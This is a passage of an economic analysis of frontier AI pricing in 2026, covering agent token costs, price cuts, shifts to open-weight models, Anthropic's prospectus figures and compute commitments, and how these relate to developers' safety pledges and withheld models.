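All of these researchers worked with list prices, test scores and records of use, and none observed what a frontier developer pays to serve its models. Nagle and Yue came closest by estimating serving cost from the prices that open-model hosts charge. Those prices are only a rough guide to cost, and they are little help in estimating the cost of serving a closed model whose size and hardware are secret.

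The 725-fold fall in price on GPQA Diamond is therefore compatible with very different margins. Suppose each 30-cent answer from o3 cost OpenAI 15 cents to produce, for a margin of 50 per cent. If that cost then fell a thousandfold, OpenAI's margin on the same answer from GPT-5.6 Luna would be more than 60 per cent. If it fell only three hundredfold, OpenAI would lose money on every answer.

Hindustan Times cites separate Epoch research, which found that the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Even a developer with a steady gross margin would have needed rapidly growing sales to cover the increase, before paying for any safety work.

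## 2026: the price cuts and what drove them

In April 2026 DeepSeek began selling V4 Flash, its cheapest open-weight model, at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices repeatedly between July and October, once by 80 per cent. Over the same months buyers moved a large part of their work, but much less of their spending, to open models.

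### What a coding agent pays for

Some of the deepest cuts were to the price of cached input. That price matters most to companies that run coding agents, because the model rereads the whole conversation at every step.

Suppose an agent takes 200 steps, reading 800 new tokens and writing 200 at each one. It rereads 1,000 tokens at the second step, 2,000 at the third and 199,000 at the last. Over all 200 steps, it rereads 19.9 million tokens, compared with 160,000 of new input and 40,000 of output.

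Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June, cost $10 per million tokens for input, $50 for output and $1 for cached input. On that model the job cost $23.50, with $1.60 for new input, $2 for output and $19.90 for rereading, excluding the surcharge for storing text in the cache. In September Anthropic priced cached input at 25 cents for Fable 5.1 and kept the other two rates the same, which brought the price of the same job down to $8.58.

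Rereading grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so it makes up a much smaller share of the bill on short jobs. With 20 steps instead of 200, it would be about a third of the cost on Fable 5. This may explain why estimates of the savings from cutting cached prices differ so widely. Woolf reckoned that the 75 per cent cut in Fable's cached price lowered the cost of using the model by 70 to 75 per cent. When Anthropic halved the cached price of Claude Sonnet 5.5 in October, it said most agentic work would become about 20 per cent cheaper, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model*. That implies cached input had been about 40 per cent of the typical bill. Cached input dominates the cost of long coding jobs, but probably not of all agent work.

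### The cuts from April to October

The table gives the cost of the 200-step job on each model, with rates in dollars per million tokens. Most of the rates come from Woolf's timeline of announcements, and the October rates are from Webmasto's *Claude Haiku 5.5 tanıtıldı, fiyatı Haiku 4.5'in onda birine indi* (2026).

| Model | Date of price | Input | Output | Cached input | Cost of the agent job |
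|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | April | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.0028 | $0.09 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | $10 | $50 | $1 | $23.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June | $5 | $30 | $0.50 | $11.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | June | $1 | $6 | $0.10 | $2.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June | $2 | $10 | $0.20 | $4.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | $5 | $25 | $0.50 | $11.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.02 | $0.48 |
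| GPT-5.6 Sol | August | $4 | $20 | $0.40 | $9.40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | $10 | $50 | $0.25 | $8.58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | $10 | $50 | $1 | $23.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | $4 | $20 | $0.20 | $5.42 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | $2 | $10 | $0.20 | $4.70 |
| GPT-6 Luna | September | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 | $0.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September | $2 | $10 | $0.10 | $2.71 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 | $0.91 |
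| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | October | $2 | $10 | $0.10 | $2.71 |

OpenAI announced the August cut to Sol as about 20 per cent for three months, which would have left the output price at $24 rather than the $20 that Woolf lists. At $24, the job would cost only 16 cents more. Haiku 5.5 has the same listed rates as GPT-6 Luna but costs almost four times as much for this job, because Anthropic charges five times as much for requests longer than 100,000 tokens. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* that OpenAI's higher rates for Luna start at 272,000 tokens.

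Between June and the end of September, the cost of the job on OpenAI's Sol models fell by 77 per cent. Woolf, who uses these models for coding, found GPT-6.1 Sol about as good as GPT-6 Astra, which cost almost nine times as much for the job.

After OpenAI's 80 per cent cut, Luna's input price was 20 cents, close to V4 Flash's 14 cents. But OpenAI charged 10 per cent of its input rate for cached text, while DeepSeek charged only 2 per cent, so the long agent job still cost five times as much on Luna as on V4 Flash.

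### Prices that stayed high

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic cut the input or output price of its most expensive model. Astra launched at twice GPT-5.6 Sol's June input price. It still made up a third of spending on OpenAI's models within two days on a gateway run by the web-hosting company Vercel, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*.

A task can also cost more even when the list price is unchanged. Claude Opus 4.7 had the same basic rates as Opus 4.6 but cost 30 to 40 per cent more per task, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*. Willison found a similar but smaller effect in Haiku 5.5, which splits the same prompt into about 1.25 times as many tokens as Haiku 4.5. Anthropic said its estimate of a 75 per cent average saving accounts for this.

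Other Chinese developers charged much more for their stronger models than DeepSeek did for V4 Flash. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, both for long agent tasks. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that the two models cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models on its gateway. In July the investor Tunguz (2026) compared prices for a mix of nine input tokens to one output token, and found that the median open-weight frontier model was only about 15 per cent cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while V4 Flash was about 90 per cent cheaper.

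DeepSeek also held its price when it released an upgraded V4.1 Flash on 17 October. Its input rates started at 15 cents, Dong-A Ilbo reported. By then, OpenAI charged less than that for GPT-6 Luna, as did Anthropic for short requests to Haiku 5.5.

### How buyers moved

Vercel's gateway passes requests from production applications to AI developers, and the company publishes monthly figures. Vercel values every request at list price, ignoring any discounts. Its open-weight category includes only the models that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai serve themselves, so the shares below exclude other open models and hosts. The September figures come from the investment newsletter Banyan Hill.

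| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11–13% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |
| September | 71% | 23% |

Google lost the most share at first, falling from nearly 40 per cent of tokens on the gateway in April to 11 per cent in July, while DeepSeek rose from less than 1 per cent to a quarter. Anthropic kept 65 per cent of spending in July and 64 per cent in August.

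The average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell by 13.6 per cent in July, before OpenAI's cut to Luna could have had much effect. The average fell because customers chose cheaper models. Vercel calculated that it would have stayed about the same if they had kept using the same mix of models as in June.

OpenRouter's customers are mainly start-ups built around AI, with some older technology firms and large companies. *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* (Walker, 2026), by OpenRouter's head of insights, reports that open models account for about 60 per cent of tokens and 26 per cent of spending. The average price paid on the platform fell from 77 cents per million tokens in January 2025 to 14 cents in late September 2026. Weekly usage rose from half a trillion tokens to 164 trillion, so total spending rose about 60-fold.

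The corporate card company Ramp has a broader sample of about 70,000 businesses, though the sample leans towards fast-growing technology firms and leaves out individual developers. Open models play a smaller role in this data. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that only 3.6 per cent of Ramp's customers used open-source or Chinese models. Even so, the average price Ramp's customers paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March to 68 cents in September. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, attributed this partly to price cuts and partly to customers moving to mid-tier models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet.

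The two kinds of evidence don't necessarily conflict. Ramp counts businesses, so a company that sends a trillion tokens to DeepSeek counts the same as one that sends a thousand. Gateways also attract developers who want to switch between models. A company that runs an open model on its own machines pays no model developer and may not show up in any of these figures.

Some large companies outside the software industry have also shifted work to open models. The telephone company AT&T runs about 40 per cent of its AI work on them and aims for 70 per cent within a year, according to Key4biz's *Le aziende Usa virano sull’AI open-weight*, which relays a Financial Times report. AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day, so each extra dollar per million tokens would cost it about $16 million a year. It also trains open models further on its own data, and its head of AI said they sometimes match or beat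 closed models on specific tasks.

The dating app Tinder's annualised spending on AI rose from $1 million in January to $10 million by July. Its technology chief told the Financial Times that the leading closed models were already intelligent enough for 90 per cent of the company's tasks, and that he might stop needing them if open models caught up. Buyers like Tinder reduce the extra amount customers will pay for a closed model (L in the price formula), even if that model keeps improving.

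### Most of the tokens, a minority of the money

Open models can account for most of the tokens but little of the spending because each token costs so much less. Vercel's August shares of tokens and spending imply that an open token cost about an eighth as much as a closed one. On OpenRouter, an open token cost about a quarter as much.

Customers also divide their work by difficulty. Open models handle much of the sorting, data extraction and routine coding, which use many tokens but need little skill. For coding work on Vercel's gateway, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens in July, while Anthropic received more than 80 per cent of the spending. Closed developers see a similar split within their own sales. In the first half of September, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 27 per cent of OpenAI's tokens and 71 per cent of its revenue on the gateway.

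Some of the open models' growth came from the more expensive ones. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 accounted for the entire rise in open models' share of spending in July, while DeepSeek's share barely changed. Their success threatens the closed developers' income more than DeepSeek's much larger volume does, because customers use them for some of the work that pays best.

But customers who want to save money sometimes stay with a closed developer and switch to one of its cheaper models. Fable 5's share of spending on the gateway fell from 13.2 per cent in July to 4.9 per cent in August. Nine in ten of the teams using it cut back, and the most common replacement was Opus 5, which cost half as much. Anthropic kept the teams that switched to Opus 5 as customers but earned less per token from them.

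### Why newcomers can charge so little

DeepSeek's earlier models compress the text they store in memory, which lowers the cost of long conversations. A similar design would explain V4 Flash's very low cached rate, but DeepSeek could also have chosen that rate to attract customers.

Competition between hosts has also grown. Walker reported that the number of model-and-host combinations serving customers on OpenRouter rose from about 330 at the start of 2026 to 1,342. For three popular open models, customers paid 43 to 89 per cent less than they would have at list prices. The host with the lowest list price was often not the cheapest, because some hosts reuse far more cached text than others.

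Many of the developers behind open models do not need to earn back their training costs from API sales. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, has income from its shopping and cloud businesses, Meta has income from advertising, and DeepSeek has had High-Flyer's support. In October, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model that it called the most capable American open-weight model so far. Three days earlier it had released Muse Wonder, a closed frontier model. Patience (2026) noted in *Patience on AI* that Meta makes no money directly from either model and has no cloud business to sell them through.

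Another explanation is that some newcomers save on research through distillation, which means training their models on a competitor's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused rival developers of doing this with Claude without permission. Because Anthropic competes with these developers, its accusation is weak evidence of how much their models depend on Claude's answers. Even if the accusation is true, distillation lowers the cost of training a model but not the cost of serving it.

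Distillation mainly affects how soon a cheap alternative appears. If it lets an open model match a closed model months earlier, the closed developer has less time to charge a premium. The developer that distils also has lower development costs to recover from sales, so it can keep its price low for longer.

### What drove the cuts

OpenAI presented its July price cuts for GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra as savings passed on to customers. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol with rewriting some of the code that runs the model on its chips, which helped lower serving cost by 20 per cent. Sol's experiments also made token generation more than 15 per cent more efficient.

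If both gains applied in full to Luna, its serving cost would have fallen by about 30 per cent (0.8 ÷ 1.15 = 0.70). That could account for Terra's 20 per cent price cut, but not Luna's 80 per cent cut. With these gains alone, the new price would cover Luna's serving cost only if that cost had originally been less than about 29 per cent of the launch price. OpenAI must therefore have started with a gross margin above about 71 per cent, made other savings, or begun selling Luna at a loss. It mentioned better routing of requests and years of earlier improvements, but did not say how much they saved.

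Sol's price did not change in July, even though it had helped find the savings. OpenAI instead offered a faster version of it at twice the price. This suggests that competition determined which models became cheaper, since Luna was the model most exposed to DeepSeek. With the announcement, OpenAI published a chart comparing models by quality and cost per task, and Woolf noted that Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro without the cut. In September, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, pointed out that Luna was cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models.

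Luna may also have been too expensive next to OpenAI's own older models. In July, GPT-5-Nano, a cheaper model from the previous year, accounted for 85 per cent of the volume that OpenAI added on Vercel's gateway. OpenAI therefore had a reason to lower Luna's price even for customers who never considered DeepSeek.

The cuts to stronger models are consistent with competition between OpenAI and Anthropic. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was considering large cuts because it expected Anthropic to make similar ones, according to Caixin's *AI巨头出现“降价潮” AI应用或向更低成本模式转变* (2026). On 30 July OpenAI cut Terra's price to $2 for input and $12 for output. Eleven days later Anthropic made Sonnet 5's temporary price of $2 and $10 permanent. On 22 September both companies announced cheaper models, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. A week later OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol with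 cached input at 5 per cent of the input rate, the same ratio as Opus 5.5. In October Anthropic matched GPT-6 Luna's prices with Haiku 5.5, at least for short requests.

Anthropic and OpenAI were competing for the same customers. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* reports that at the start of 2026 Anthropic received at least three quarters of what OpenRouter's customers spent on the two companies, but by September it received about half. David Hsu, who runs the software company Retool, said it had moved mostly to OpenAI, mainly because of the GPT-5.6 models, and was spending about 20 per cent less as a result. He also objected to Anthropic's rule of keeping data from Fable 5 users for 30 days.

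Open models put some pressure on this part of the market too. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 were the closest open rivals to Sol, Sonnet and Opus for agent work, and both appeared shortly before the August and September cuts. Patience argued that open models can set prices without winning much of the market, because sellers lower their prices to keep customers. That would explain how prices could fall among Ramp's customers when so few of them used open models. But competition between OpenAI and Anthropic would have the same effect, and the dates alone cannot show how much each contributed.

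Lower serving costs probably contributed to the price cuts. Anthropic gave them as the reason for Opus 5.5's lower price, and it still charged the September rates in December, so the cut was not a brief promotion. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argued instead that the cheapest models were priced below serving cost and that private lenders were covering the losses. DeepSeek's published costs and the LMSYS test are evidence against this for the Chinese models of 2025, which sold for more than they cost to serve. It could still be true of Luna and Haiku, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published serving costs for its cheapest model.

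## What company accounts showed about margins in 2025 and 2026

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its share prospectus (Form S-1), the document an American company must publish before selling shares to the public. It contained the first detailed accounts of a frontier developer's costs. They ran to the end of June, just before the deepest price cuts, and Anthropic added third-quarter figures a week later.

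Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) compares the first half of 2026 with the same period in 2025. The last two rows are Tom's Hardware's own estimates.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Gross margin | 12% | 85% |
| Computing for all purposes | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
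| Free use, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Between early 2025 and early 2026, revenue grew 14-fold while the cost of serving customers grew 2.3-fold. That cost therefore fell from 88 cents to 15 cents per dollar of sales.

Anthropic's prices fell between the two periods, notably with Opus 4.5 in November 2025. If the average price of its tokens halved over the year, the cost of serving each token must have fallen by about 92 per cent to produce these margins. Lower prices had therefore not reduced Anthropic's margins up to June 2026, because its costs fell faster.

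Better engineering is one likely reason. Another is that Anthropic had more demand than its chips could serve. It said it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", and Tom's Hardware thought this shortage had held serving costs down. A company short of chips has few idle machines to pay for and little need to offer discounts, so some of the margin could disappear when chip supply catches up with demand. Anthropic warned that margins may narrow as new hardware arrives before the revenue it will support.

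### What the 85 per cent leaves out

Cost of revenue covers only the computing that serves paying customers. Anthropic records cloud companies' share of the Claude sales made through them under sales and marketing. After partner fees and marketing, Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue. Subtracting the cost of free use of Claude would lower that by up to 4 cents.

The largest cost that gross margin leaves out is research and development, which includes the computing for training new models, for experiments and for Anthropic's own use of Claude. Safety research also needs computing, but the main cost lines do not separate it from work on more capable models. The gross margin shows how much money Anthropic had for both kinds of work, but not how Anthropic divided that money between them.

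The margin also depends on how Anthropic splits its computing bill. It runs all its chips as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides the cost between serving, training and research. If $1 billion of the computing recorded outside cost of revenue had been spare capacity kept ready for customers, counting it as a cost of revenue would have lowered the gross margin to 79 per cent. DeepSeek's published serving cost also depends on how computing is divided between these uses.

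### If prices had halved

The first-half figures show how much a developer with high margins could lose in a price war. The table varies price and volume and holds everything else constant.

| First half of 2026 | Revenue | Serving cost | Left after serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | $16.29 billion | $2.38 billion | $13.91 billion |
| Half the price, same volume | $8.14 billion | $2.38 billion | $5.76 billion |
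| Half the price, same volume, half the serving cost per token | $8.14 billion | $1.19 billion | $6.95 billion |
| Half the price, twice the volume | $16.29 billion | $4.76 billion | $11.53 billion |

In the second row, Anthropic keeps a high gross margin of 71 per cent. But its gross profit of $5.76 billion would not cover the at least $5.93 billion it spent on computing for training, research and internal use, let alone salaries. Its operating loss for the half-year would have been between $7 billion and $9 billion, depending on how far partner fees fell with sales, compared with an actual loss of $693 million.

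Cheaper serving would have offset little of a price cut. When serving takes only 15 cents of each dollar of revenue, halving its cost saves 7.5 cents, while halving the price loses 50. With both halved, as in the third row, the gross margin is still 85 per cent but the gross profit is half what it was. Efficiency gains could offset deep price cuts in early 2025, when serving took most of the revenue, but by 2026 only higher sales could.

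At half the price, doubling the volume would have kept Anthropic's revenue the same but reduced its gross profit, because serving twice as many tokens costs more. Its operating loss would have grown to about $3.1 billion. To keep its gross profit at $13.91 billion, Anthropic would have needed 2.4 times the volume. Demirer and colleagues estimate a short-run price elasticity of demand just above one, which implies that volume would a little more than double.

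A developer that is already short of chips can get the extra computing by renting more chips at short notice, at a higher price, or by taking them from its researchers. If Anthropic had served the doubled volume entirely from its research and training pool, that pool would have shrunk by 40 per cent, but the gross margin would still have been above 70 per cent.

### The third quarter

The amended filing of 2 November added figures for July to September. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the quarterly revenue and operating results, and notes that the interim accounts are unaudited. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports $18.81 billion of spending on computing over nine months. Subtracting the first-half figure gives the third-quarter figure, and the same kind of arithmetic fills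 the other gaps in the table below.

| 2026 | Revenue | Computing | Revenue per dollar of computing | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.73 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | −$1.67 billion |
| April to June | $11.56 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$0.97 billion |
| July to September | $16.96 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | −$0.57 billion |

Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter but returned to a loss in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing bought under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Without the donation-matching charges, it would have made a third-quarter operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

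Anthropic also publishes an adjusted figure that excludes items such as pay in shares. By that measure, its operating income rose from $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion while its margin fell from 19 to 15 per cent, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026).

The net loss of $104 billion over nine months is the least useful figure in the filing for judging margins, because about $94 billion of it came from financing instruments, mainly notes that convert into Anthropic shares. As the company's valuation rose, so did the value of what it owed the holders, and it had to record that increase as a loss under accounting rules. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's cash flow for the first half at a positive $3.9 billion.

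### Costly chips or lower prices?

Revenue per dollar of computing fell from $2.08 to $1.72, which could be due to more expensive computing, lower prices for customers, or a decision to do more research. The ratio counts all computing, including training, so it can fall while the gross margin stays the same.

Anthropic's explanation fits the numbers. At the second quarter's ratio of computing costs to revenue, $16.96 billion of revenue would have needed about $8.15 billion of computing, $1.7 billion less than Anthropic spent. If the $5.0 billion of short-term computing would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts, the difference explains the whole fall in margin. That is a premium of about 52 per cent, which is high but plausible for capacity rented at short notice. The calculation assumes that Anthropic bought little short-term computing in the second quarter. In *Anthropic's Q3 figures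 show a slowdown in growth* (2026), Digitec guesses instead that temporary discounts on computing from SpaceX had expired, which would also have raised Anthropic's costs rather than lowered its prices.

Anthropic's own price cuts came too late to explain much of the fall. Opus 5.5 went on sale with nine days of the quarter left, and Fable 5.1 had been out for a month at most. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 cost customers about 40 per cent less per task than its predecessor, and that Fable 5.1 cost 25 per cent less on typical workloads. If Opus brought in half of Anthropic's revenue and Fable a tenth, and customers saved the full amount without using the models more, the two cuts would have lowered the quarter's revenue by less than 3 per cent. They would have had to lower it by 17 per cent to account for the whole fall.

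Competition could also have reduced revenue per dollar of computing less directly, if sales came in below plan while the computing bill was fixed. OpenAI cut its prices in July and August, and some of Anthropic's customers left or moved to cheaper Claude models. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. Mowshowitz blamed a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's, along with customers' objections to the company's data retention rules. But if a lack of customers had been Anthropic's main problem, it would have had little reason to rent $5 billion of expensive extra chips, unless it wanted them for research.

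The third quarter is therefore weak evidence that a price war was reducing margins. Anthropic claimed it made the September price cuts "while preserving our margins". NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports that the company's run-rate revenue, recent sales scaled up to a full year, rose from about $71 billion to $81 billion in October. That 14 per cent rise was about the average monthly pace of the third quarter. It shows that growth in volume more than offset the price cuts, but not what Anthropic paid to serve that volume.

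### Bills that stay when customers leave

Anthropic's computing contracts limit its financial slack far more than its serving costs do. Its minimum purchase commitments were about $55 billion at the end of 2025. By 10 November 2026, its purchase commitments and leases totaled $900.9 billion, almost all for computing, and some ran to 2045. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion in likely payments under deals with no fixed dollar amount.

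These are the largest contracts, with the terms that Tom's Hardware drew from the prospectus and Rijo's updated figure for Google.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Five-year leases | Only on a default |
| Google | About $121 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| SpaceX's AI arm | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | At 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
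| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only for a serious breach or late delivery |

Anthropic must make minimum payments to Google and Amazon whether or not it uses the machines. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), Reuters saw an earlier, confidential version of the prospectus with at least $518 billion of planned spending, and reported that about 80 per cent of it either could not be cancelled or would be owed regardless of use. The SpaceX contracts are the main exception, so Anthropic could drop that large expense fairly quickly if sales fell.

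Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion of its commitments in the year to September 2027, which is 87 per cent of a year's revenue at October's pace. If prices fell by 13 per cent and customers did not buy more, these payments would take all of Anthropic's revenue, leaving nothing for staff or partner fees. Tom's Hardware estimated that the five biggest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers had delivered all the capacity.

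Much of this trouble would not show up in gross margin. If customers left, Anthropic could move the chips that had served them to research. It would then count the cost of those chips as research and development instead of cost of revenue, so gross margin could hold steady even though revenue had fallen and total costs had not changed.

In a downturn, the contracts leave Anthropic short of money but with plenty of computing power, because it must pay for the chips anyway and using them costs almost nothing extra. A safety team might then find it easier to get chips than in a good year, but harder to hire people. But managers could equally give all the spare chips to the next training run.

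### The cash behind the commitments

Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before its initial public offering. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the $70 to $78 range it had set eight days earlier. The offering raised $81.3 billion, the most ever for an initial public offering. About $79.4 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Business partners bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

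Together these sums come to about $237 billion before fees and taxes. Even with no revenue, that would cover more than three years of commitments at the rate due by September 2027, but only about half of the $452 billion that Anthropic expects its contracts to cost before the end of 2030.

Investors still expected Anthropic to have future earnings when they bought its shares, although they knew about the cheap models, the summer's price cuts and the third-quarter loss. CNA's *Anthropic's quarterly loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that some had lowered their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion after seeing financial details shortly before the filing. Investors paid $83 a share, which valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion including staff options. The shares closed at just over $97 on the first day of trading, while American share indexes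 hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

Anthropic may find it harder to borrow than to sell shares. According to Digitec, the investment firm Blackstone expects rating agencies to place Anthropic just below investment grade. That rating would raise the interest Anthropic pays on any bonds.

Anthropic's new shareholders have little say in how it spends the money. Its seven founders together hold a share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, elects four of the seven directors. The business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). They still have influence as suppliers, because Google, Microsoft and Broadcom provide computing that Anthropic depends on.

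Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, linked money to safety on the day of the listing, saying that the company's stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". This is the slack argument made by someone who controls the budget, but he didn't give a figure.

### What Anthropic told investors about competition

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by the token, with a smaller share from subscriptions (MarketWatch, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*, 2026). A price cut or a lost customer therefore affects its income quickly. Anthropic warned investors that its growth "may not be sustainable" and that it might need more financing "sooner than expected", according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). It also expected to use more short-term computing in the near future, which would keep pressure on its margins regardless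 of prices.

The main competitive threat Anthropic described was that rivals could gain an edge by developing models faster (*Anthropic eyes $1.4 trillion IPO valuation* (2026)). Mowshowitz read the prospectus as a plan to have Claude improve its own successors, with a claim that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if this failed. Such a plan could use up almost any amount of spare money that might otherwise go to safety.

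Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, thought Anthropic might be profitable for another quarter or two before returning to losses, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, a group that probably includes AI developers training their own models on Claude's answers (Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026)). That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion on nine months of sales. Some of Anthropic's revenue therefore probably came from competitors who were using Claude's answers to catch up.

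Turning customers away may cost less than those figures suggest. When demand for chips exceeds supply, the capacity that a banned customer was using goes to another paying customer. The same holds for a customer refused on safety grounds. A developer therefore loses little revenue by being selective while chips are scarce. That advantage disappears once the developer has spare capacity, which is also when price competition is likely to be strongest.

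### One company's accounts

OpenAI filed its prospectus confidentially, so there is no public breakdown of its costs to compare with Anthropic's. In November it was seeking another $30 billion from private investors before a possible listing early in 2027. Like Anthropic, it could still expect to raise money after a summer of price cuts, regardless of their effect on its margins.

DeepSeek's figures for one day in early 2025 allow a rough comparison between Anthropic and a low-cost rival. DeepSeek's theoretical gross margin was 85 per cent, the same as Anthropic's a year later and far above Anthropic's 12 per cent at the time. DeepSeek's true margin was lower because it gave much of its service away, but it may well have exceeded Anthropic's even though DeepSeek charged less.

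Even at an 85 per cent gross margin, DeepSeek made only $1.86 on a million output tokens of R1. Anthropic's Opus models cost $75 per million output tokens at the time. If the company's average margin applied to them, it made $9 on the same number of tokens. DeepSeek would then have had to sell almost five times as many tokens to earn the same gross profit.

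## 2026: safety testing, safeguards and withheld models while prices fell

Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise in February 2026, when its funding was growing fast. Later, both Anthropic and OpenAI held back models or training runs in the same months that they cut prices. These events do not seem to fit the view that price competition reduces safety work. If it did, developers should have done less of that work after the steep price cuts of July to October than before. The decline should have started at companies with thin margins, and in work that customers don't pay for, such as research on future models.

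### The pledge Anthropic dropped in February

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sets out how the company decides whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Anthropic originally promised to stop training a model that reached a given level of ability unless it could be certain the model would be safe, according to Semafor. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic now publishes goals, called "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", and grades its own progress towards them.

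Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made no sense to bind the company alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world is no safer if one developer pauses while the rest carry on. His reasoning is close to Armstrong's racing model, in which how cautious the leader is depends on how close the runner-up is.

Kaplan's explanation did not mention money, and Anthropic had more of it than ever. Investors had valued the company at about $4 billion when it made the promise. In February 2026, it raised another $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, according to Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. The post does not claim that the higher valuation caused the change. But a shortage of money is a poor explanation for dropping the promise, because Anthropic had kept it when it had much less money.

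Other developers made similar changes. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had seven experts grade nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The report concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so these changes came before the summer's price cuts. Cheap open models had been on sale for more than a year by then and may have made the leading developers feel less secure, but a strong rival model at any price would have had the same effect.

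### Holding back Mythos

In the month it dropped the pledge, Anthropic was withholding its strongest model, Claude Mythos, from general release, though selected organisations could use a version called Mythos Preview. Amodei later wrote on X that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

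In June, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale with extra safeguards, and offered Mythos 5 only to approved partners. In September, it also restricted Mythos 5.1 to vetted organisations because of the model's abilities in cybersecurity and biology.

The four-month delay was as long as the average lag Epoch AI measured between closed and open models, so it could have been expensive. But it may have reduced Anthropic's lead more than its revenue. Demand for Anthropic's coding tool was so strong that spring that the service had frequent outages, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic had no chips to spare, so it could have sold Mythos widely only by serving less of its other models.

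### What misuse classifiers add to the bill

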